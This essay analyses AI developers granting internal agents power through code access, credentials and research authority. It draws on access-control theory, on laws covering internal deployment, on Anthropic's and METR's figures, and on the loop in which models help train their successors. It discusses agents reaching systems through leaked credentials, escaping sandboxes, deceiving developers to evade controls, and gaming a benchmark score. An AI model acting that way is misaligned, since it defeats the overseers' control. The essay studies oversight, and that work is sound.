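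California still regulates internal use, but treats it separately from deployment. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

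Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't define "extensively". Ten researchers might let a model run experiments all day, while three thousand employees use another to tidy their emails. The first use is probably more dangerous, but a company could plausibly argue that only the second is extensive.

New York uses the same definition of "deploy" and the same two phrases about internal use, but its law also imposes a duty before a model has any users, inside the company or out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, so a regulator won't learn from it which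 models the staff are using. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act has no comparable clause expressly covering internal use, but Pistillo argues from the Act's definitions that it is covered. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", and one way a company can put a system into service is to supply it "for own use in the Union". A developer whose European staff use its coding agent seems to fit both definitions.

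It is less clear whether the act covers internal use of a general-purpose model apart from the system around it, because the act's duties for such models begin when a company places one on the market. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and puts that system into service. Since a model needs software and permissions around it to do much useful work, Pistillo concludes that the act could cover most models that AI companies use internally.

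But the same recital exempts models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for an agent that only tidies the staff wiki. The claim looks weak, though not absurd, for an agent that writes the training code of the next commercial model. Pistillo calls the question of coverage open. Kwon and Casper reach much the same view of the European rules, but they rely on his analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

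The EU's code of practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, is clearer. Its glossary defines use of a model as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". Signatories must also report on a model's past and expected use, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", which describes AI research inside a developer. But that report is due when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the company's high-level description of its safety procedures.

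In early 2025, before California and New York enacted these laws, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public release. The two states then chose the narrow meaning and dealt with internal use separately. Narayanan and Kapoor could do the same instead of using "deployment" to cover everything that matters.

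### A model that acts during training or testing

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use two categories, development and deployment, and a model still being trained or tested fits neither well.

Developers now train agents largely by trial and error. The model attempts a task in a sandbox by issuing commands, a program scores the result, and the training run adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process repeats many thousands of times. An evaluation works in much the same way, except that nobody adjusts the model afterwards. In both cases the model runs commands and changes files, but nobody has adopted it. The company wants the scores and usually discards the model's work.

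A model being tested in a sandbox has power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense because it can modify its environment, though that environment is small if the sandbox contains it. The claim about deployment doesn't cover this model, even if use inside the developer counts as deployment, because a company that is testing a model hasn't yet decided to use it for anything.

Training, testing and use can also overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of the late-stage training of Claude Opus 4.6, during which the company deployed several snapshots, or copies of the unfinished model, "for provisional internal use and evaluation", and staff used them more and more widely over time. It would be hard to identify the day on which development ended and deployment began.

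The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system is put on the market or into service. Pistillo thinks this arguably exempts everything that happens before internal deployment. On that reading, the act would not cover most evaluations of new models, though signatories of the code of practice promise to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life.

California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The definition sensibly excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", since otherwise developers would have to report every successful test for deception. That exception wouldn't cover a model that escaped from a test of something else, such as its hacking skills. But the escape would count as an incident only if the model had deceived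 its developer and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe, or if it met the definition of another kind of incident, all of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An escape that involved no deception and injured no one might therefore go unreported.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that control is easiest during testing, because the company doesn't need the model's work and so can disconnect the machine from the internet and wipe it afterwards. That is a good answer for many tests, but it conflicts with another of their arguments. They criticise benchmarks for measuring tidy tasks that only loosely resemble real work, and they think the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. For an agent, realistic conditions mean working tools and live networks, so tests that reveal more about how a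 model would behave with access also tend to give it more access.

"AI as Normal Technology" replies to the paperclip story that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone let it make consequential decisions. Internal use also weakens this reply, because the first of those settings comes before there is any evidence of reliability. At that stage the company relies entirely on the sandbox.

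Narayanan and Kapoor could repair the claim by tying risk to access instead of deployment. Risks would then arise when somebody connects a model to things it can change, whether the purpose is to sell, use, train or test the model. The repaired claim keeps the premise their four-step argument depends on, that capability alone gives a system no power. It also fits the joint statement in Asterisk, whose signatories want independent auditors to evaluate systems "as they are trained and at the end of training". But they would have to drop the advice to worry less about development and concentrate on deployment. If a company develops its models by letting them act, its engineers are granting access throughout development, often well before anyone decides that a model is ready to use.

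## Code access and credentials as granted power

If risks arise when somebody connects a model to things it can change, they depend a good deal on how much each connection lets the model change. Inside an AI developer, the most common connections are code access and credentials. The person who approves them sees a short list, perhaps one repository and one cluster, but the agent can usually affect more than what is listed, for reasons that computer-security researchers worked out decades before AI agents were in use.

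### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to keep statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file, which also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

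Every program worked as designed. The customer had no permission to change the bills but could tell the compiler where to write, and the compiler had that permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the customer and the company and could not specify which of them it was opening a given file for.

*Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on access control, distinguishes permission from "authority", which is what someone can actually do. In its example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't. If Alice also has permission to send Bob messages, and she sends him copies of the file, Bob can read its contents. His authority depends on who has which permissions and on what Alice does with hers, so a list of Bob's own permissions won't show it.

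A security team can still work out a limit on what Bob can affect. It assumes that every program will do anything its permissions allow, and follows all the permitted paths outward from Bob. He can't affect anything off those paths. He might be able to affect anything on them, although the team can rule out more if it knows how some of the programs behave. For example, if Alice is a program that only sends the first line of a file, Bob can't reach the rest. Miller and Shapiro are reasoning about models of computer systems and leave out hidden channels. A real system with a security flaw has more paths, which studying permissions won't reveal.

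The rule of least privilege goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when somebody suspects misuse. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" here could mean permission or reach, and that the two differ enormously.

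They illustrate it with two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. In the first, the copying program takes the names of two files. Since the user might name any file, the program has to run with all of the user's access to the file system. In the second, the user's command interpreter opens the two files and hands them to the program, which then needs no access to anything else. The engineer in the illustration of a developer's working day used the first method when he pasted in his own credential.

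### An agent with three permissions

Suppose a company gives an agent permission to merge code into a repository, start jobs on a computing cluster, and read and write records in a log store, which keeps a history of what programs have done.

The company also has a build service, which runs merged code to turn it into a finished program. The build service can call a signing service, which attaches a digital signature proving that the program came from the company. A release service sends out anything with that signature, which changes the product the public uses. The agent has no permission to use any of these systems, but its code runs in the build service and can reach the product from there through signing and release. If we count every system on a permitted path, the agent's three permissions give it a possible reach of seven systems.

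| Change to the arrangement | Systems the agent might still affect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Repository, cluster, log store, build, signing, release, product | 7 |
| Agent loses access to the log store | All but the log store | 6 |
| Release service stops trusting these signatures | Repository, cluster, log store, build, signing | 5 |
| Build service can no longer call the signing service | Repository, cluster, log store, build | 4 |
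| Merged code no longer runs in the build service | Repository, cluster, log store | 3 |
| Agent loses access to the repository | Cluster, log store | 2 |

The log store and the repository are each one permission on the access list. Revoking access to the log store removes one system from the agent's reach, while revoking access to the repository removes five. Cutting the link between building and signing removes three systems from its reach without changing its permissions.

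A software company can't cut that link, because it has to release software. It could borrow another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys, held by different people or programs. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes. Here the signing service could refuse any build containing the agent's code until a named employee also approved it. Whether the agent's code reached the product would then depend on how carefully that employee reviewed it.

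Seven is an upper limit, and how much of it the agent can use depends on its skill. To make a change of its own choosing in the product, the agent would have to write code that does something extra when the build service runs it, get the signing service to accept the result, make the package look like an ordinary release, and have the change work once it arrives. If an agent has an even chance at each of these four steps, and the chances are independent, it will succeed about one time in sixteen. Under the same access rules, an agent with a 90% chance at each step will succeed about two times in three.

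If a faulty line of code passes the tests, the usual process builds, signs and releases it, whoever wrote it. A weak agent can therefore cause far-reaching accidents, even though it can do little that requires deliberate steering.

A skilled agent may also find paths that nobody mapped. Suppose the company has stopped merged code from running in the build service and believes the agent's reach has fallen to three, but a badly written program has been copying a credential for the signing service into the log store. An agent that recognises the credential and knows how to use it can get from the logs to signing, release and the product, so its reach is six. A less capable agent with the same permissions would not know to use the credential, so its reach would stay at three.

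*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2024) gives auditors terms for this. It defines an AI system's affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do with any affordances, its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the ones it has, and its reachable capabilities include what it could do with affordances it might later obtain. The paper's example is the language model GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could succeed if it had a web browser and used it to find a calculator. In the invented company, using the signing service is among the skilled agent's reachable capabilities as soon as the credential appears in the logs.

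Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, which agrees with the claim that capability alone gives no power. But they expect highly capable systems to be more likely to end up with affordances nobody intended, because such systems are more attractive to thieves and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of the company. This argument is about future systems and is not based on measurement. They advise that any proposal to expand a system's affordances, during or after training, should trigger an audit. They name root access to a supercomputing cluster, meaning unrestricted control of it, as an excessive affordance for a system in training.

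Some permissions need extra scrutiny because they can be used to gain others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself resources or raise its own privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder had already explained that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. An agent with permission to issue credentials might start with one entry on the access list and eventually be able to obtain any other.

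### What developers have disclosed

Writing about internal deployment in April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of what affordances developers gave their internal systems. They could only describe conceivable ones, which included reading the company's algorithms and safety mechanisms, writing training code, adding it to the repository without waiting for anyone, and, in the extreme case, changing the system's own weights or the mechanisms meant to oversee it. Developers have since disclosed more, but mostly about how much code their models write.

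Before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code as a research preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%. That figure covers lines merged to production, the software that runs the company's services. It is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

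Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of selling shares to the public, reports that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. "Contributions" may not mean quite the same as lines merged to production, so some of the rise since May could come from a change of measure. A headline in the French trade publication LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), applied the figure to Claude's own code, although the company's code includes a great deal besides Claude.

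Google's comparable figure comes from a 2024 report, cited by Stix and colleagues, that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Best practice at the time was for a human engineer to review and accept such code. OpenAI has described a coding model that helped engineer itself, and has published the chart Willison examined, which shows its researchers' rising spending on AI.

All of these figures measure work, and a model can do a lot of work with little access. If engineers still copied Claude's text out of a chat window and ran it themselves, Claude could in principle write all of Anthropic's code without access to any of its machines. Anthropic's account does offer some evidence about access, though. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, when Claude "began to run code" instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster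 in 2026, as models began to work on their own for longer. But the models were also improving throughout, so the chart doesn't show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from wider access. Anthropic adds that agents can now hand hours of work to other agents, so a permission that a manager gave to one agent may serve a whole group of them.

In Anthropic's most specific example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer set Claude to work on the problem with "little more than some text content and cluster access". Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

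This is a clear case of granted power. A person decided to give an AI system access to the machines that train the company's models, for a reason most engineers would find convincing. Anthropic doesn't say how broad the access was or whether it ended when the crashes stopped.

The episode also shows a difficulty with least privilege, the rule that an engineer should grant only the access a task requires. The task here was to find out what was wrong, and nobody could know which settings, jobs or records mattered until somebody had found the fault. An engineer can quickly list the access needed to repair an export button. But to "investigate why the network slows down under heavy load", Anthropic's example of a more open-ended assignment, the agent may need to look at everything.

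One way around this is to give the agent almost no access at first and let it request more. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access by default, partly because mistakes then tend to be noticed quickly, when someone who can't get in complains. Each request would give an employee a chance to consider it. Reviewing requests would also take time while tens of thousands of jobs were crashing, and an engineer under that pressure would be tempted to approve whatever the agent asked for. Stix and colleagues note that developers have weaker incentives to make a system safe for their own staff than for customers, while wider access makes the system immediately more useful.

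### Review, reversal and who feels the effects

A defender of the AI-as-normal-technology view could accept all of this and still doubt that "power" is the right word, because people review the code, the company can undo changes, and the effects stay inside the firm.

Suppose the agent in the seven-system example can only propose code, and an engineer decides whether to merge it. The agent has lost a permission, but it could still reach all seven systems, because the engineer might approve its changes. It is in Bob's position, with the engineer as Alice. Its power now depends on how she reviews its changes. If she reads each one closely and rejects the bad ones, she keeps most of the power over the repository. If she approves nearly everything after a glance, most of that power has passed to the agent, even though the access list hasn't changed.

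Anthropic's engineers review Claude's work, but by the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines exaggerates the gain in productivity, but it is close to the right measure of a reviewer's workload, since somebody has to read each line. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes would need eight hours to give the new volume the same attention. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw "an ever-present temptation" to remove such bottlenecks and let AI do larger tasks from end to end. They expected the resulting loss of control to make companies reconsider.

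Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, also Claude, which reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran it over past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot site. That is a respectable result, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but it doesn't show how many ordinary bugs the reviewer catches. It is less clear whether the reviewer supplies a second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. They wanted two keys so that no single accident or deception would be enough to defeat the protection, and a blind spot shared by the writing and reviewing models is a single accident. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using AI to oversee AI, but they mean simpler, more reliable systems watching more capable ones. It is a harder question whether any reviewer, human or not, would hold up against a model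 trying to get past it.

The reply about reversal is strong for code alone. A repository keeps its history, so an engineer can restore last week's version in minutes. The reply is weaker for later effects. The company can withdraw a faulty release, but some customers will already have used it. It can't recover the computing time a bad job used, or make a password secret again after an agent has disclosed it from the logs. Tymshare's engineers could take away the compiler's licence, but that did not restore the bills.

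Taking away an agent's access has the same limitation. The agent can't merge anything more, but the code it merged last month keeps running until somebody finds and removes it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that withdrawing access in the middle of a job can badly disrupt the work, while letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the access was a mistake. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to cut off an agent halfway through repairing a cluster.

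Reversal also requires somebody to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that reliably recording break-ins could replace preventing them, because a clever attacker can alter the record. In the invented company, the agent can write to the log store, where an engineer would look to find out what the agent had done. The company could easily fix this, once it thought of doing so, by letting the agent add records without changing old ones.

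An agent has power even if its changes can be reversed, because the definition of power as the ability to modify one's environment doesn't require the modification to last. Similarly, a planning officer whose decisions residents can appeal still decides what gets built. Reversibility does affect how bad the consequences can get. That matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control, and it gives them a good reason to be calm about an agent that only edits code.

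The claim that effects stay inside the firm is the weakest of these replies, at least for Anthropic. The 80% figure is a share of production code, and an incident on claude.ai affects the public. In April 2026 Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier level in an API, the interface other programs use to access a service. The engineer in charge guessed that the work would have taken a person four years. The effects were good, but an agent that can make hundreds of small changes to a service could also make it less reliable.

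Narayanan and Kapoor worry about effects of this size. They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, causing catastrophic data loss. They say that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident. An agent inside a developer could come near that position without directly controlling anyone's device. If its code goes into an update that the release service sends to every customer, that code reaches their devices.

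Some internal work affects only the company itself, such as a script that tidies one team's files, and the reply holds for that work. To rely on the reply more widely, a company would have to show the limits of what its agents can reach and affect, directly or through other systems.

### Permissions whose reach nobody foresaw

Hardy asked who was to blame. It could not be the programmer who wrote the code for the debugging notes, because that code was correct at the time. In Hardy's words, "it became wrong" when the engineers gave the compiler its licence. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it wasn't obvious what to change. The system's rules for opening a file were already so complicated that they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

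The engineers had wanted the compiler to write one file of statistics. Saltzer and Schroeder's definitions support different answers to whether they also granted it power over the bills. Their glossary defines granting as giving a person or program access to certain information, so the engineers granted the compiler access to everything in the directory, including the bills. But they call a change to stored information unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, so the compiler overwrote the bills without authorisation, although it had permission.

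An everyday example suggests how both answers can be right. A woman lends her neighbour a house key so that he can water the plants, forgetting that her car key is hanging in the hall. She has given him the ability to drive her car, and she can withdraw it by asking for the house key back. If he drives the car, he still takes something she did not offer. Power is an ability, so on this account the neighbour's power over the car is granted, even though using it would be a kind of taking.

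If a woman gives a man the key to a room, it would be a stretch to say she has also granted him whatever he could get by picking the lock on her desk. For an agent, a reasonable line between granted and acquired power is the end of Miller and Shapiro's permitted paths. If every link on a path works as somebody set it up to work, the people who made the grants have granted everything the agent can reach along it, even if nobody traced the path. If the path depends on a flaw, or on a credential that a program leaked into the logs, they have granted only the starting point. So an agent that reaches the product through the build service holds granted power over it, while one that uses the leaked credential holds acquired power.

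An uncomfortable consequence of this line is that a company can grant a power that nobody in it decided to grant. In the invented company, a manager gave the agent three permissions. Another team let the build service call the signing service, and a third had the release service trust the signatures, perhaps years before the company had any agents. Each decision was sensible, but together they let an AI system change the public product, which nobody had decided to allow.

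Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, as reconstructed in four steps, has a problem whether or not such reach counts as granted. If it doesn't, some of an AI system's power does not come from people's decisions about its access, autonomy and resources, and the third step fails. If it does, the third step holds, but the fourth becomes much harder to meet, because people can keep their decisions restrictive only if somebody works out what those decisions add up to, and does so again whenever another team adds a link. Such reach is better described as granted, since the company can always take the permissions away. But the idea that an organisation decides how much power to give a system then fits each permission better than it fits the total.

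"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to probe their own systems and repair what they find. This suggests a partial way to check how much power an agent's code access and credentials give it. A company could have one agent trace what another could reach with them, probably faster and more thoroughly than a committee of managers would.

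Hardy's remedy was for the engineers to give the compiler a token for the statistics file and nothing else, and for the customer to supply a token for the file that should receive the notes. (He called these tokens "capabilities", a term unrelated here to what an AI system can do.) A customer without a token for the bills could not have got the compiler to overwrite them, even if the engineers had never thought of the danger. The same method would suit an agent that needs access to one folder of logs for one night. It doesn't help much with code access, because a company merges code so that other systems will run it, and even a narrow token for the repository can't limit what the code does when it runs.

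## Research authority as granted power

Research authority is influence over experiments, their interpretation and the next model's training. Unlike code access and credentials, it may not appear on any access list, though even for those the list may be a poor guide to their effects. In the illustration of a developer's working day, nobody gave the agent permission to choose the next large model's training data, but it nearly made that choice because the researcher had a meeting and the half page looked sensible.

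Four grades describe how much of this influence an agent has in most cases. They roughly follow Anthropic's description of research as deciding what to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

| Grade | What the agent does | In the illustrated working day | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Carries out an experiment that someone else has set | Starts thirty runs and restarts two | Computing time, files, measurements |
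| Proposal | Suggests experiments | Picks the mixtures to compare | Which questions the company has answers to |
| Judgement | Decides what the results mean | Cancels five runs and ranks the rest | What the staff believe |
| Direction | Chooses what the next model learns from, and what for | Recommends one mixture, which the researcher adopts | The next model |

An agent that can start runs has power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because it modifies its environment each time it starts one. Proposing runs gives an agent this power only if it can also start them itself, or if people run whatever it suggests.

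Judgement is harder to classify. An agent that ranks experiments decides which measure to emphasise and which odd result to leave out, so it could write two quite different reports about the same thirty runs. To that extent it can change what the staff believe and do, and the staff are part of its environment. A thermometer also affects what people wear, and nobody thinks it has power over them, but a working thermometer can give only one reading at a given temperature.

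Direction modifies the next model, which will probably take over the current model's access along with its work.

### What a human signature keeps

AI companies can let agents do most of this and still have a researcher sign the final decision. As with code review, whether people keep the power to decide depends on how the researcher uses that signature. If she would also have signed a worse recommendation, her signature only records a choice the agent made. Similarly, British bills still need royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and Parliament decides what the laws say.

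The researcher also can't choose an option she never sees. Suppose the agent compares thirty mixtures and shows her the three it judges best. She can choose among those three, but the agent has already ruled out the other twenty-seven, and she would have to look at the raw results to find out whether it was right to do so.

If researchers approve 99% of an agent's recommendations, the company can't tell from that rate whether the agent is very good or the researchers aren't reading what they approve. It could find out by occasionally swapping in deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many get through, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images their screeners check.

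The researcher's signature matters even when she signs without reading, because she can start reading tomorrow or take the agent off the project. She keeps the power to stop the agent, although the agent chooses the mixture from week to week.

### Claude's part in Anthropic's research

The public evidence is strongest for execution. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training runs do not go 52 times faster. But the model is now far ahead of people when somebody else has set the goal and the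 measure.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents also proposed the experiments. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that reached 70% would score 50%. Two researchers scored about 23% after roughly a week, while the agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

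The comparison was uneven because the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the researchers, though $22.50 an hour is cheap for research. The agents designed every experiment and shared findings with each other, which gave them nearly complete authority over what to propose. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that improved the score more than they solved the problem, although methods often fail at larger scale for ordinary reasons. Either way, anyone who relied on the 97% alone would have thought the problem was closer to solved than it was.

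Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in an investigation. It used real sessions from between January and March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, either figure could easily be off by eight points.

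Anthropic had picked moments when a person went wrong, and it says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share *p* of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model would then beat the researcher in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of cases, which exceeds one half only if researchers go wrong in more than about 68% of their decisions. This estimate is crude because many decisions fall between the two sets, but it suggests that in early 2026 researchers were still better at choosing the next step.

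None of this measures how well Claude judges results, yet Anthropic already uses it as a judge. Claude decided who won in the detour test. Claude also decides whether coding sessions succeed, and Anthropic's figure of 76% success on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026 comes from those judgments. The 127 strong moves were a check on bias. Claude sided with the researchers in four fifths of them, which a judge that simply favoured AI would not have done.

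Anthropic's broadest estimate also depends on ratings by its own models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work.

Claude's share of the work, 26%, may not match its share of the authority. The figure overstates Claude's influence if it led many small investigations while people decided what the next model was for, but could understate it if those investigations produced most of the evidence people used to decide. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

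### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside a developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

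METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When other developers' models are included, the figure is 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

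METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace, which is roughly the original rate plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows with training compute and with the efficiency of the methods. If each used to supply half the growth and only the methods have sped up, the methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the total. If the methods used to supply two thirds, they must improve two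 and a half times as fast. To allow for some doubt about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Better methods depend on labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work.

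Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, up from a median fourfold gain in a March poll of 130 employees in its research teams. The agreement with Cotra's figure is not strong evidence for it, because earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic got this acceleration without letting AI direct the research. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Letting AI carry out research tasks and giving it some authority over proposals was apparently enough to affect how soon the next model arrives.

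### An arrow from power back to capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram shows capability leading to power, and they hope to prevent that step. The main objection is that research authority also lets power lead to capability, because a system with power over research can use it to develop more capable AI.

Suppose a company lets its model run experiments on the cluster in January, then freezes the model's permissions for the year. By June the model has helped train a better one, which takes over with the same permissions. The new model has more power because it can do more with those permissions. It is also a better researcher, so its own successor arrives sooner. The power of the company's AI has grown at an increasing rate since January, even though nobody has granted it new permissions.

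This is a problem for the last step of the four-step argument, that people can keep access restrictive while capability grows. In that step, capability grows elsewhere, at its own pace. Inside a developer, people's decisions about what access to give a model also partly determine how fast capability grows, so they can't manage the two separately.

The loop also weakens the process by which Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to gain access, proving reliable over time. If a model takes a year to build a good record and its replacement arrives after four months, the company must either keep restarting the trial or assume that the new model is as trustworthy as the old one. That assumption is risky if the old model helped choose the new one's training data. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but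 less understood". This is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than for people who rely on alignment, because they want controls that work whatever a system's aims. But a company that widens access because of past good behaviour is relying on those aims staying much the same.

The objection doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. How explosive the loop could become depends heavily on how long each cycle takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. Suppose each cycle doubles capability. If every cycle takes six months, growth is exponential. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into one year, and in theory capability becomes infinite by the end of it. Runaway growth of this kind requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, and the paper shows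 that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Large training runs take months, which makes a generation time near zero hard to imagine at present, though smaller updates could shorten the cycle considerably.

Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the backward arrow exists only because a company lets its models do research. Research authority is therefore granted power, and the company can withdraw it. But withdrawing it would slow the company considerably, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A company that reasons this way has a strong incentive not to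 withdraw research authority, even though it can.

### Bottlenecks outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that there are limits to what faster research could achieve. A footnote to the joint statement in Asterisk quotes them as saying that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because "the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems" can't be overcome by improving the systems' technical design.

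One such bottleneck is real-world experience. In their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents must test them in real conditions to find failures to learn from. Collecting that data takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that anyone will build it in a laboratory. They accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy it within the decade.

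Others have made similar arguments. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* predicts that a data centre full of geniuses would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease if it were largely separated from the rest of the economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people overstate how far internal deployment would help capable systems get around such obstacles, because faster model development doesn't remove them.

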